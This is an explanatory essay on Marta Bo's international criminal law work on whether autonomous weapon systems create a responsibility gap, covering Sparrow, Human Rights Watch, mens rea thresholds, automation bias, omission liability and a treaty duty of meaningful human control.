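# Marta Bo on whether autonomous weapons create an unavoidable responsibility gap

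## The argument that nobody can be held responsible for an autonomous weapon

Marta Bo is an international criminal lawyer who studies whom a court can punish when an autonomous weapon system (AWS) unlawfully kills civilians. An AWS is a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself once someone has activated it. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Killer Robots* (2007), and the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch, in *Mind the Gap* (2015), argued that in many such cases there is nobody a court can punish, which lawyers and philosophers call a responsibility gap or accountability gap. Bo agrees that the gap exists, but she writes in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) that "we should not accept this accountability gap as inevitable". She traces it largely to older weaknesses in the law of war crimes, which she would repair.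 The Asser Institute (2020) reported that she has also called for a treaty that obliges humans to keep control of such weapons.

Bo is a senior researcher at the Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague, and an associate senior researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). According to the Asser Institute's profile *Dr Marta Bo LL.M*, she completed her doctorate at Genoa in 2015 with a thesis on human rights in the arrest and prosecution of pirates, and has worked at the International Criminal Court (ICC) and the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. She became known for her work on weapons through a four-year project at the Graduate Institute in Geneva on who bears criminal responsibility when lethal autonomous weapons are involved in war crimes. According to Gaeta and Bo's *Introduction* to the resulting 2023 journal issue, Paola Gaeta led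 the project, the Swiss National Science Foundation funded it, and Bo was a research associate throughout. Her post at the Graduate Institute ended in July 2022, according to SIPRI's profile *Dr Marta Bo*.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

No treaty defines an autonomous weapon system (AWS), and Gaeta and Bo point to a survey that found at least twelve definitions. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) defines an AWS as a weapon that, once activated, can identify and select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. A weapon that a person supervises and can override still counts as autonomous, because it can do all this without that person's input.

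Such a weapon compares what its sensors detect with a target profile, a general description that people load in advance. Sparrow mentions an anti-tank munition that homes in on the sound tanks make. He also describes a US Air Force project, the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System, for a small munition that was to search 33 square miles for targets such as missile launchers and armour, and to choose among three warhead settings according to what it found. Whoever launches a weapon of this kind may not know which vehicle it will strike, or where or when, because something in the weapon's surroundings triggers the strike. Bo and colleagues observe that people therefore make parts of the decision to use force earlier than with an ordinary weapon, based on assumptions about what the battlefield will look like when the weapon gets there.

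### What a conviction requires

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law on how parties to a war may fight, contains three rules that bear on such attacks. The rule of distinction allows forces to attack only military targets. They may not aim at civilians or launch an indiscriminate attack, one that strikes military targets and civilians without distinction, for instance because nobody has directed it at a specific military target. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker can expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. An attack does not break this rule merely because it turns out worse than anyone could have expected. The rule of precautions requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target and to choose weapons and methods that spare civilians. They must also cancel or suspend an attack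 once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm will be excessive, a duty clearly relevant to a weapon that selects its target after launch.

A breach of these rules can make a state responsible, but a prosecutor has to prove more to convict a person of a war crime. The main definitions come from Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions, and the Rome Statute of 1998, which founded the ICC. Both require a material element (*actus reus*), meaning the forbidden conduct and sometimes a forbidden result. For an attack on civilians, Additional Protocol I requires that someone died or suffered serious injury, while under the Rome Statute it is enough that the accused directed the attack at them. Both treaties also require a mental element (*mens rea*), a guilty state of mind. The accused must have acted "wilfully" under Additional Protocol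 I and "intentionally" under the Rome Statute. No court can at present convict a machine, so both elements must be present in a human being who committed the crime or took part in it in a way the law recognises, such as ordering or assisting it.

The worry about autonomous weapons is that the weapon carries out the attack, but no human has the state of mind required to be held responsible for it.

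States of mind come in degrees, however, and much of the later argument is about which degree is enough. Bo (2022), in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*, uses a case in which a weapon programmed to attack a tank instead attacks a bus full of civilians, and an operator fails to step in. Suppose the operator could have stopped it. The highest degree is direct intent, which she had if she let the attack run because she wanted the passengers dead. If she did not aim to kill them but was virtually certain they would die, she had indirect intent. A lower degree is recklessness, which applies if she saw that the weapon might mistake the bus for a tank and let it continue without justification. Civil-law systems have a closely related concept, *dolus eventualis*, which applies if she foresaw that the weapon might hit the bus and accepted that outcome.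 She was negligent if she never noticed the risk but a reasonably careful operator would have. If nobody in her position could have foreseen the error, the deaths were an accident.

On Bo's reading, either intent or virtual certainty satisfies both treaties. Lawyers disagree about how far criminal liability extends to less culpable mental states, and her account of the responsibility gap depends heavily on that disagreement.

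### Sparrow's argument from the ethics of war

Sparrow imagines an aircraft directed by an artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms and made clear that they want to surrender. He stipulates that there was no targeting error and no confusion in the orders. The machine acted with full knowledge of the situation and for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden or that the bombing would frighten other soldiers who saw it. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should be charged when the machine does it.

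Sparrow holds that fighting justly requires that someone can bear moral and legal responsibility for the deaths one causes. He argues that killing people when nobody is prepared to answer for the decision disrespects them by treating them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. The rules of just conduct in war (*jus in bello*) must also apply to someone, and the demand that fighters tell legitimate targets from illegitimate ones presupposes that we can say who made the attack. Finally, without identifiable culprits there can be no prosecutions, and people would fight wars knowing this.

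He considers a weapon unethical when its nature makes it *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible for the deaths it causes. He suggests that anti-personnel mines are wrong partly because nobody takes responsibility for the decision about who steps on them. He does not require that someone be responsible for every death, since accidents happen in war, and he counts these as regrettable failures to live up to the principle.

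The next premise concerns autonomy. Sparrow imagines future weapons that learn from experience, revise their own "beliefs" and "values", and act for reasons that their makers cannot predict. If an agent is autonomous in this sense, its actions originate in it and reflect its own ends, and to that extent nobody else can be responsible for them. Existing weapons, such as munitions that listen for tanks, fall well short of this, and Sparrow says they raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. He claims that blaming a human for what a weapon does becomes less fair as the weapon becomes more autonomous.

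He then considers who might be held responsible, starting with the programmers. They are to blame if they were negligent, but they may not have been. If they clearly told the buyer that the system sometimes attacks the wrong target, whoever sends it into battle anyway has taken on the responsibility. More fundamentally, a machine that learns will make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

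Armed forces themselves prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible. When a gunner's shells land off target, the officer who gave the order to fire is held responsible for the deaths, since he accepted the risk when he gave it. The same reasoning could apply to an officer who orders the use of an AWS. Sparrow replies that this treats an AWS as merely an inaccurate weapon, when its main appeal is that it may be more accurate than a dumb one. An AWS differs from other weapons because it makes choices. The officer's orders influence those choices without determining them, and at some point it becomes unfair to punish him for a decision that was not his.

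The remaining candidate is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that holding something responsible makes sense only if punishing or rewarding it does. Docking a robot's wages, locking it up or destroying it would be punishment only if the robot suffered, and suffered in a way that moved us, so that we would feel we had seriously wronged it if it later turned out to be innocent. He doubts that machines will ever meet that standard. If they did, they would be moral persons, and sending them to war in place of soldiers would only put different persons at risk.

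Sparrow argues that a weapon can be too autonomous for its commander to be held responsible for what it does, yet not autonomous enough to be held responsible itself. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make real decisions that their commanders do not fully control, but who are not fit to be punished because they cannot grasp the moral dimensions of what they do. The problem can arise even when a weapon is reliable, since a child assassin might be a surer way of killing a particular enemy than a bomb dropped from a great height. Sparrow thinks machines will reach this intermediate level of autonomy and remain there for the foreseeable future.

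So an army that uses such weapons must either hold nobody responsible for the killings, which wrongs the victims, or blame the officer, which wrongs him. Sparrow concludes that deploying the weapons would be unethical either way.

Sparrow does not think that having a human approve every strike would solve the problem, though the US Army's programme manager assured him by email that this was the plan. He expects the requirement to weaken over time, because the time available for decisions in air combat is becoming too short for a human, an enemy can easily attack the radio link to the operator, and once one country drops the requirement, its rivals will have strong reason to follow. Even while the requirement lasts, he thinks it leaves responsibility unsettled. A pilot who fires at an icon that software has marked as hostile is relying on the software, and if the marking is wrong, it is unclear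 how far the pilot is to blame.

The argument depends mostly on the step about the commander. Someone who thinks that an officer takes on all the risks of an unpredictable weapon by launching it will hold the officer responsible. Sparrow's answer requires the machine to really choose, in a sense that he admits must remain "somewhat mysterious", and he gives no test for when a weapon does so. One can accept the argument as he states it and still doubt that it applies to a munition that matches sensor readings against a target profile. In a later article, Sparrow based his objection on the claim that autonomous weapons fail to convey respect for enemy combatants, or even convey disrespect. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to him, disputes that accepted weapons are any different.

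### Human Rights Watch's argument from existing law

Human Rights Watch's argument, made in a report written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, does not depend on a theory of machine choice. The report covers "fully autonomous weapons", which select and engage targets without meaningful human control, including weapons with too little human supervision to make a practical difference. In 2015 Human Rights Watch said that these weapons did not yet exist. It concedes that a state that used one could fairly easily be held responsible. It focuses on individuals because punishing them deters others and acknowledges to victims that someone wronged them, and because IHL obliges states to prosecute war crimes.

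The machine itself cannot be held responsible. It could do the forbidden act but could not form the intent, international tribunals have jurisdiction only over natural persons, and it could neither suffer from punishment nor learn from it. Until now, a human has selected the target, and a court could try that person. An autonomous weapon selects the target itself, so there is no such person to try.

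Human Rights Watch allows an exception for deliberate misuse. An operator or commander who deployed the weapon intending it to kill civilians would still be directly liable, and the exception applies to programmers and manufacturers too. Otherwise, the human only deployed a weapon that then launched an unlawful attack he probably did not foresee. On this account, it makes no difference whether the weapon is compared to a subordinate soldier who acted without orders to commit the crime or to a rifle that did something its user had no reason to expect. Even where there was intent, the operator and programmers could each blame the other.

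Command responsibility, a superior's liability for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates, looks more promising because it reaches commanders who gave no criminal order. Human Rights Watch finds four obstacles. A robot cannot commit a crime in the full sense, so the commander has no subordinate's crime to answer for. The commander may not know enough about the weapon to foresee the attack. He cannot punish the weapon, and may be unable to stop something that acts faster than he does. For the same reasons, he may lack the "effective control" that the doctrine requires. Lawyers separately dispute whether the doctrine suits a weapon at all. The practical worry is that nobody could be held accountable for a time. When a soldier murders civilians, a court can try the soldier even if his commander suspected nothing, but a robot could repeat its unlawful attacks until a human had reason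 to know of them.

Civil suits are the natural fallback because they can deal with carelessness. Human Rights Watch mainly examines US law, reasoning that victims who cannot win there are unlikely to win elsewhere. The US government is immune from suits over policy choices, combat activities and harm that arises abroad. After the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner, immunity barred the heirs' claims against both the government and the maker of the air-defence system. Product liability would also be hard to establish. A car whose brakes fail is presumably defective, but a civilian's death does not show that a weapon malfunctioned, since IHL tolerates some incidental civilian deaths. A no-fault fund would pay victims without blaming anybody, which Human Rights Watch regards as compensation but not accountability.

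Human Rights Watch prefers a ban to limits on where armies may use the weapons because it distrusts such limits. Defenders of cluster munitions used to give the example of a lone military target in an empty desert, but even generally responsible militaries then used them widely in populated areas. Human Rights Watch also argues that permitting some uses would create the cases that the law cannot handle. A treaty prohibiting development, production and use would, it argues, prevent those cases, be easier to enforce, and stigmatise the weapons even among states that did not join.

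Human Rights Watch cites Sparrow on why nobody can punish a machine, but their claims differ. Sparrow thinks that convicting the commander would be unjust even if a court could do it, and a legislature cannot cure that injustice by rewriting the offence. Human Rights Watch predicts that under current law most prosecutions would fail and most civil suits would never reach judgment. A change in the law could prove that prediction wrong, but the changes Human Rights Watch considers are compensation schemes. Its account of direct criminal liability rests almost entirely on intent, and it discusses recklessness and negligence mainly under civil law.

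There is little in either argument about the operator who watches the weapon turn towards the bus, sees that it may be making a mistake, and does nothing. Human Rights Watch excludes her because its definition of "fully autonomous" doesn't cover weapons under effective human supervision. But under the definition Bo and colleagues use, she is operating an AWS.

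## Where Bo locates the gap in war crimes law

Bo's 2022 post for the law blog Opinio Juris is largely about that operator. Bo finds three weaknesses in the law that could keep a court from convicting the operator. First, lawyers disagree about whether failing to stop an attack can amount to committing one. Second, neither Additional Protocol I nor the Rome Statute defines a separate war crime of indiscriminate attack. Third, it is unclear whether a person who knowingly risks civilian lives, without wanting or expecting anyone to die, has the mental state required for a war crime. All three problems are older than autonomous weapons, and a lawyer defending an artillery officer could raise any of them.

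Even if a court treated the operator's failure to stop the weapon as an attack, the prosecutor would still have to say which crime it was.

### An attack that nobody aimed at civilians

The charge of attacking civilians fits poorly because the operator sent the weapon after a tank. Bo expects attacks with autonomous weapons to violate the rule against indiscriminate attacks more often than the rule against attacking civilians directly, though she notes that misidentifying a target does not automatically violate the rule of distinction. War crimes law covers only part of what IHL prohibits. Both treaties criminalize direct attacks on civilians and disproportionate attacks, but neither makes failing to distinguish a crime in itself.

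The crime of disproportionate attack is little help in the bus case. Additional Protocol I confusingly defines it using the words "indiscriminate attack", but requires proof that the attacker knew the civilian losses would be excessive. The Rome Statute requires harm that is "clearly excessive" in relation to the "overall" military advantage. Coco (2023) points out in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* that the accused must also have judged that the harm would be clearly excessive. An operator who thinks her weapon is attacking a tank on an empty road has made no such judgement.

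International courts have got around the missing crime by treating indiscriminate attacks as attacks on civilians. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia did this in the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, and the ICC did it in 2019 in the case of the Congolese rebel commander Bosco Ntaganda. According to Coco, the ICC uses the indiscriminate character of an attack as evidence that the accused meant to attack civilians, but the accused must at least have known that civilians were in the area. Bo and colleagues add that a commander's failure to take precautions can in principle be evidence of the same intent.

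Bo thinks the crime of directing an attack against civilians fits indiscriminate attacks poorly. Someone who commits that crime has chosen civilians as the target, whereas an indiscriminate attack involves a "lack of targeting", and the person who launches it is usually taking a risk. The courts' solution looks weaker still when the weapon is autonomous. A court can infer a good deal about what a general wanted if his guns shell a crowded city for months, but if a user loads a weapon with the profile of a tank, a court would naturally infer that she wanted to hit tanks. The prosecutor would need further evidence, such as proof that she knew how badly the weapon distinguished tanks from buses.

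Lawyers may not even agree that the attack was indiscriminate. Bo and colleagues ask whether an attack on several separate targets without human approval still counts as directed at a specific military objective. Additional Protocol I forbids attackers to treat distinct military objectives as a single one, so the answer may depend on whether the targets belong to a larger, identifiable objective. There is also no agreed standard of precision or reliability below which the weapon itself counts as indiscriminate.

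### What the operator had in mind

If the prosecutor overcomes these obstacles and shows that the attack caused the passengers' deaths, the verdict depends on the operator's state of mind and on which treaty's definition the court applies.

| The operator's state of mind | Additional Protocol I ("wilfully") | Rome Statute ("intentionally") |
|---|---|---|
| She wanted the passengers dead (direct intent) | Guilty | Guilty |
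| She was virtually certain that they would die (indirect intent) | Guilty | Guilty on Bo's reading, though not everyone agrees |
| She foresaw that the weapon might hit the bus and accepted it (*dolus eventualis*) | Guilty on the usual reading | Disputed; ICC rulings point to acquittal |
| She saw the risk and took it without justification (recklessness) | Guilty on the usual reading | Not guilty on most readings |
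| She missed a risk that a careful operator would have noticed (negligence) | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Nobody in her position could have foreseen the error (accident) | Not guilty | Not guilty |

The usual reading of "wilfully" comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross's commentary on Additional Protocol I. It excludes ordinary negligence but includes recklessness, which the commentary describes as the attitude of someone who is not certain of a result but accepts that it may happen. Many civil-law lawyers would call that *dolus eventualis*. The Yugoslavia tribunal followed this reading in *Galić* and later cases, although Bo and colleagues note that some scholars still contest it.

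The Rome Statute is stricter. Article 30 requires "intent and knowledge" unless the Statute provides otherwise. For a result such as death, the accused must have meant to cause it or have been aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In the Jean-Pierre Bemba case in 2009, ICC judges read that phrase as requiring near certainty and ruled out *dolus eventualis*. Bo cites the 2014 judgment against the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga for the court's current interpretation. Lawyers disagree about whether the word "intentionally" in the crime of attacking civilians merely repeats Article 30 or sets a looser or stricter requirement. Coco reports that the German scholar Kai Ambos would require the attacker to aim at harming civilians, so even an operator who was virtually certain of harming them might not be liable.

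A reckless operator could be guilty under Additional Protocol I but not under the Rome Statute. But the Protocol also requires the prosecutor to prove that the attack caused the deaths, which Bo and colleagues expect to be harder when nobody can reconstruct how the weapon reached its decision.

Whether a careless operator is criminally liable also depends on the country that tries her. Additional Protocol I has no court of its own, and states write its crimes into their national laws in different ways. Some states punish certain war crimes committed through negligence, while others treat the same carelessness as a matter for military discipline or an administrative penalty. In the United States, ordinary laws on negligent killing might apply, but soldiers are immune from them for acts that comply strictly with IHL.

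### Why a lower threshold would catch only some users

In *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021), Bo argues that the Rome Statute's crime of attacking civilians should be read to cover *dolus eventualis* and recklessness. She focuses on semi-autonomous weapons and on targeting decisions that people make with AI's help. Someone who launches such an attack knowing that it may kill civilians, and who accepts this, has done something criminal that an intent standard captures poorly. The Asser Institute (2021), in a summary of her article, calls such attacks "unintentional" because civilians were not the target, but a human has still knowingly risked their lives. In an example from her 2022 post, an operator realises that civilians are mixed in with military targets, dismisses the risk and lets the attack go ahead.

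This proposal could criminalize attacks that IHL permits. Most commanders who attack near civilians foresee that some may die, and the rule of proportionality often lets them proceed. If foreseeing and accepting that risk were enough for guilt, these commanders would be guilty even when their attacks were lawful. Recklessness can avoid this problem because it requires that the risk was unjustified, and a court could treat an attack that complied with IHL as justified. A court that adopted *dolus eventualis* would need a similar limit.

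Bo concedes that in most cases of human-machine teaming, even *dolus eventualis* would not be enough to convict the human. Both of the lower standards require that the accused noticed the risk and either accepted it or took it without justification. Autonomy changes the "cognitive environment" in which people make decisions, so they may never notice the risk. Bo had raised this problem in a paper for the conference We Robot (2019), where she considered users who cannot assess a complex and unpredictable weapon, users who rely on it too much, and users who distrust it and so ignore information they need.

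Psychologists call this kind of excessive reliance automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output even when other available information contradicts it. A closely related problem is complacency, when people monitor a machine less carefully because they assume it is working. Coco's main example is a US Patriot missile battery that in March 2003 misidentified a British military aircraft as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile. The operators had about a minute to decide. They could have overridden the system but trusted it, partly because they lacked proper training, and the aircraft's two crew members died.

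The experiments Coco describes suggest that this was not peculiar to one crew. People with an automated aid did better than people without one when the aid worked, but worse when it made an error, even though they were free to ignore it. Pilots trusted systems such as engine-fire detectors too much even when they knew the systems were fallible. The bias tends to be stronger when the machine is more reliable, so an operator whose weapon has correctly identified a thousand tanks may be poorly prepared when it mistakes a bus for one. It also tends to be stronger when the human has a smaller role in the process, and when she has to watch several machines or combine monitoring with other work.

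Teaching operators to distrust their weapons is only a partial solution. Coco notes that too little trust in a computer's assessment reportedly helped cause the *Vincennes* disaster.

Opacity makes the risk harder to see, even for an attentive operator. Greipl (2023), in *Data-driven Learning Systems and the Commission of International Crimes*, distinguishes predictability (what a system will do) from explainability (why it does it). A system that keeps learning can come to behave in ways that have little to do with its original programming. It is also harder to predict on a battlefield than on a chessboard, because a battlefield changes constantly and the system's sensors detect only part of it. Greipl argues that these features make it difficult to show that a user was aware of what "will occur in the ordinary course of events", as Article 30 may require. She worries about this even when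 people use such systems to commit crimes on purpose. Speed adds to the difficulty, because an operator may not have time to work out that something is wrong.

These psychological facts matter legally because an honest mistake can be a defence. Coco explains that an operator who honestly believed that the bus was a tank lacked the knowledge and intent that the ICC requires. The belief need not have been reasonable, although judges may doubt that the operator held a wildly unreasonable one. The mistake can also defeat a charge of recklessness, because someone who is sure that the machine is right does not perceive a risk that it is wrong. It would not necessarily defeat a charge of negligence.

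How many users would escape liability under Bo's lower threshold depends on how specific their awareness of the risk has to be. Nearly everyone who operates a weapon knows that it sometimes makes mistakes. Recklessness would cover a great many operators if that general knowledge counts as foreseeing the risk to the bus, but few if the operator must have realised that this weapon might make this kind of mistake in these conditions. Zamani, in *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability*, describes the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik's proposal to give commanders rigorous technical training so that they do not act on only a vague awareness of possible harm. Such training would presumably prevent some mistakes, and it would also make it harder for a commander to say afterwards that he had not understood the danger.

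Bo's prediction about "most" cases is therefore less secure than her point about the knowing gambler. Much of the evidence on automation bias comes from civilian aviation, and it shows that people overtrust machines more often than one might expect, not that most operators would perceive no risk. In the 2022 post, Bo also says that poor understanding and speed may make operators more prone to take risks. Under pressure, one operator may see the warning signs and gamble while another never sees them, and a lower threshold would allow a court to convict only the first.

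### How much of the problem is autonomy

Bo thinks the ICC's strict reading of Article 30 is only part of the problem, because she says a more generous reading would not solve it in most cases. Zamani accurately presents her as a critic of the strict reading, which he says "entrenches" a responsibility gap, and the 2022 post does describe the gaps as "pre-existing". But he leaves out her point about the limits of a more generous reading.

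She also explains how autonomy worsens each of the old weaknesses. People will increasingly supervise attacks that a weapon carries out, so more of their failures will be omissions. Errors in identifying targets, which tend to produce indiscriminate attacks, may become more likely, although she acknowledges that other scholars dispute this. The weapons' opacity and speed encourage risk-taking. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020), another post for Opinio Juris, she went further and wrote that when autonomous processes come between a human and an attack, "foreseeability is irremediably affected".

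Bo's use of "irremediably" appears to conflict with her 2025 reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, in which she disputes that there will always be accountability gaps for targeting mistakes. The two positions are compatible only if something other than a broader reading of intent can make up for the lost foresight. Bo proposes human control over the weapon while it operates.

War crimes law could cover truly unforeseeable harm only by abandoning the mental element. Bo and colleagues accept this limit, stating that an individual cannot be criminally responsible for behaviour she had no ability to foresee. They also take seriously the theory of "normal accidents", according to which accidents are inevitable over a long enough period in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. Designers may be unable to calculate how often such accidents will happen, and bad data, lost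 communications and enemy interference can cause them, as can faults in the weapon. Some states have said they would never deploy autonomous weapons that keep learning in use.

Foreseeable accidents are difficult to distinguish from unforeseeable ones. An operator may be surprised when a weapon mistakes buses for tanks, even though proper testing would have revealed the problem. Bo and colleagues want states to sort possible accidents into those that people could and should have foreseen and those that nobody could. They suggest that a weapon's manual and the legal review that states conduct before adopting it could help establish what a user ought to know. If a user employs the weapon in conditions that the review did not authorise, a prosecutor can offer that as evidence of knowledge or intent. If the design prevents any user from foreseeing the weapon's effects, Bo and colleagues doubt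 that fielding it would be lawful. The decision to deploy it would then be the wrongful act, even if the operator genuinely did not know what it would do.

### The incentive not to find out

This assumes that users try to understand their weapons. Kwik argues in *I Plead Ignorance* (2026) that the law may give them a reason not to. Modern AI is unpredictable and unintuitive, so users can remain ignorant of the danger to civilians even after a weapon has killed some. Kwik models how a user's state of mind changes when she hears about an earlier incident and then either investigates or does not. He concludes that the law rewards users who neglect their IHL duties to monitor their weapons and study the results of attacks, because what they do not learn cannot be used to convict them.

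Suppose the operator's weapon has hit one bus and she is about to launch it again. If she investigates and finds that it misidentifies long vehicles as tanks in low light, a second launch at dusk looks reckless or worse. If she dismisses the incident as a freak accident, she can say after the next one that she knew of no particular danger.

This objection applies to Bo's proposed threshold as well as to the present one, and in one respect more strongly. A user can learn that her weapon is somewhat unreliable without much legal danger under a standard of virtual certainty, but under a standard of recklessness that knowledge may be enough to convict her, so she has more reason to avoid it. But news of the first bus may make her aware of a risk, and then refusing to investigate would not protect her. Kwik argues that this awareness is easier to avoid with AI than one would expect.

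Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts in some legal systems treat a person as knowing a fact if she realised it was highly probable and avoided confirming it so that she could deny knowledge. Coco discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Tim McFarland to read the Rome Statute in this way, but no ICC decision has endorsed it. Even if one did, the prosecutor might still be unable to show that the operator intended to target civilians. The doctrine also would not apply to someone who stopped asking questions before the danger looked probable.

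Bo's work contains part of an answer. *Criminal Responsibility by Omission for Failures to Stop Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2023) bases liability on a legal duty to stop an unlawful attack and the capacity to do so. A user could then not defend herself merely by saying that she did nothing, but the required state of mind would still be missing. The duty to verify targets comes closer to answering Kwik's objection, but Bo points out that neither treaty makes it a crime to neglect that duty.

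A crime of negligence would remove most of the incentive, since it would punish users for failing to find out what they should have known. Bo and colleagues ask states to clarify which careless conduct deserves criminal punishment and which calls only for discipline. Coco goes further and suggests that legislators consider negligence or even strict liability, which requires no guilty state of mind, with lower sentences than for intentional crimes. He cites early studies in which people who had to answer for their decisions showed less automation bias, though he notes that the finding is contested. Bo and colleagues warn that automation bias could make negligence hard to prove too, because a court would have to decide whether a reasonably careful operator with the same screen and time to decide would also have trusted the weapon.

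## Bo's remedy: liability for failing to stop an attack and a treaty duty of human control

Bo wants courts to consider not only the launch of a weapon but also whether someone supervising it should have stopped the attack. In her 2020 post for Opinio Juris, she points out that deliberately using an autonomous weapon to kill civilians is already a war crime, but she thinks that more often a supervisor will recklessly or negligently fail to stop a weapon that has gone wrong. She relies on a study by SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross, which concluded that people seem to need to supervise such weapons in all but the most static and predictable settings. Supervision here means being able to approve or veto a strike, abort the task or switch the weapon off.

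Bo gives a further reason in her 2025 reply to Heller, which is that many armed forces plan to combine people with machines rather than replace them. Britain's Ministry of Defence has made this its "default approach". The people in such teams would mostly supervise. Her prediction fits the operator who watches the weapon turn towards the bus, but not a munition that selects its target after flying out of radio range, when nobody can stop it.

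### How doing nothing can be a crime

The treaties define the relevant war crimes as actions, such as launching an attack or directing one at civilians. The operator sent her weapon after a tank and then did nothing. Most national legal systems would still let a court treat her inaction as equivalent to an act, under a doctrine called commission by omission. The Asser Institute (2023), summarising Bo's article on the subject, gives the example of someone who watches a person drown when he could easily have saved them. The example is incomplete, because in many countries a passing stranger would not be guilty of homicide, while a lifeguard might be because he has a legal duty to rescue swimmers.

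To convict the operator under this doctrine, a prosecutor would have to prove that the operator had a legal duty to stop the attack, was able to stop it, and failed to, and that people died as a result. The prosecutor would also have to prove the state of mind the crime requires.

Bo finds the duty in the rule of precautions in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I. Lawyers disagree about whether IHL binds individuals directly or only the parties to a conflict. Bo thinks individuals have the duty either way, because most states impose it on them through national law, military manuals or rules of engagement.

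In her 2022 post, Bo concedes that one could distinguish an operator who only monitors an attack from someone who carries it out. But she argues that the duty to suspend an unlawful attack covers those who execute it as well as those who plan it, and that this is a good reason to apply it to operators. National criminal law also recognises "guarantors", people who must protect others from a danger under their control, whether that danger is another person or a thing. Bo classes autonomous weapons as things, so she can treat the operator as a guarantor without settling Sparrow's question of whether the machine really makes choices.

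The operator must also have been able to do her duty. Most national systems require this, as did the Yugoslavia tribunal. Bo quotes the lawyers Marco Sassòli and Anne Quintin, who say it depends on who has the "practical possibility" of taking precautions and knows enough about the risks, not on formal authority alone.

To establish causation, the court would ask whether the passengers would have lived if the operator had aborted the attack. That question is probably easier to answer than why the software classified their bus as a tank.

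Gaeta argues in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* that whoever uses the weapon always performs the material act of an unlawful attack, so there would be no need to rely on an omission for that element. Even if she is right, Bo's approach has an advantage in proving the mental element. An operator may launch a weapon expecting it to hit a tank and, a minute later, see a bus on her screen. If the crime consists in failing to stop the attack, the prosecutor has to prove only what the operator understood at that later moment, not that she foresaw the error before launch. Human control can therefore make up for some of the foresight that operators lose when a weapon is autonomous.

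### Which courts could convict

The doctrine fits Additional Protocol I fairly well. Article 86 obliges states to repress grave breaches, the violations they must treat as crimes, when these result from a failure to act by someone who had a duty to act. Commission by omission also appears to apply only to crimes that include a result, and the Protocol's crime of attacking civilians meets this condition because it requires a death or serious injury. But Article 86 addresses states, so if a country's criminal code has no general rule on omissions, its courts may be unable to convict under the Protocol alone, depending on how its constitution treats treaties.

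The Rome Statute is a much weaker basis for this liability. It has no general clause treating omissions as equivalent to acts, and its drafters deleted one from an earlier version. Scholars disagree about whether the ICC can still punish such omissions. The doctrine also seems to apply only to crimes that require a result, and the Statute's crime of attacking civilians does not require one. Bo cites the legal scholar Knut Dörmann, who holds that failing to suspend an unlawful attack is a war crime only if the failure is evidence of an intent to attack civilians.

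Bo's remedy would therefore work mainly in national courts, which would often be trying their own country's soldiers. In her 2025 reply, she names a lack of political will as one reason so few cases about unlawful attacks reach court, and commission by omission does nothing to change that.

### A duty to keep humans in control

Suppose two operators are each supervising a weapon that turns from the tank to the bus. The first has a clear picture, half a minute to react and a working abort button. She sees that the vehicle may be a bus and lets the attack continue. She had the duty and the ability to stop it, and a court applying Additional Protocol I could convict her on the basis of recklessness. The second operator is watching a dozen weapons at once. Her picture freezes, and she gets two seconds' warning. She formally has the same duty but could not have stopped the attack in time, so on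 Bo's account she is not guilty.

An army could put the second operator in front of a screen, call this supervision, and leave nobody who could fairly be convicted. To prevent this, Bo proposed in the 2020 post that states accept a treaty obligation to ensure meaningful human control, which roughly means that people understand a weapon well enough, and have enough power over it, to direct and stop its attacks. Each state would then turn the obligation into specific duties for individuals in its military law and rules of engagement. It would have to decide who holds which duty, taking into account the weapon, the stage of its use and how armed forces divide up targeting decisions. It would also have to make sure these people could carry out their duties.

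Human control would make blame possible by giving someone both a duty to stop the attack and the means to do it. Blame would also be fair, because courts would convict only people who had both. Bo calls meaningful human control a "responsibility attractor", a phrase from Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini.

In *Criminal Responsibility by Omission for Failures to Stop Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Bo describes the ability to supervise, intervene and stop an attack as a precondition for criminal responsibility in at least some of the situations she expects. She writes that without this ability there would be no accountability for unlawful attacks that autonomous weapons cause. Taken literally, this claim is too strong, since she accepts that a person who deliberately uses such a weapon against civilians is guilty under existing law. The claim is more plausible for cases like the bus, where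 nobody set out to harm a civilian.

Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic have also proposed a treaty with a general obligation to maintain meaningful human control and positive obligations to ensure it. Bo shares both ideas, but the two groups also want a ban, while her post is about what human control would allow a court to do after an attack. The proposals may be closer in practice than this suggests. If a state must ensure that a human can stop an unlawful attack, it would be barred from using a weapon in a way that is too fast for anyone to stop.

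### When supervision is only nominal

Bo acknowledges that the speed and scale at which autonomous weapons operate make supervision difficult. Her 2025 reply gives the example of Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people as targets. One source told the magazine +972 that staff often served as a "rubber stamp", spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure that it was male. Lavender is a decision-support system rather than an autonomous weapon, because it proposes targets and humans decide whether to attack. But its users had to approve each strike before it happened, and an operator who can only veto strikes could easily check even less.

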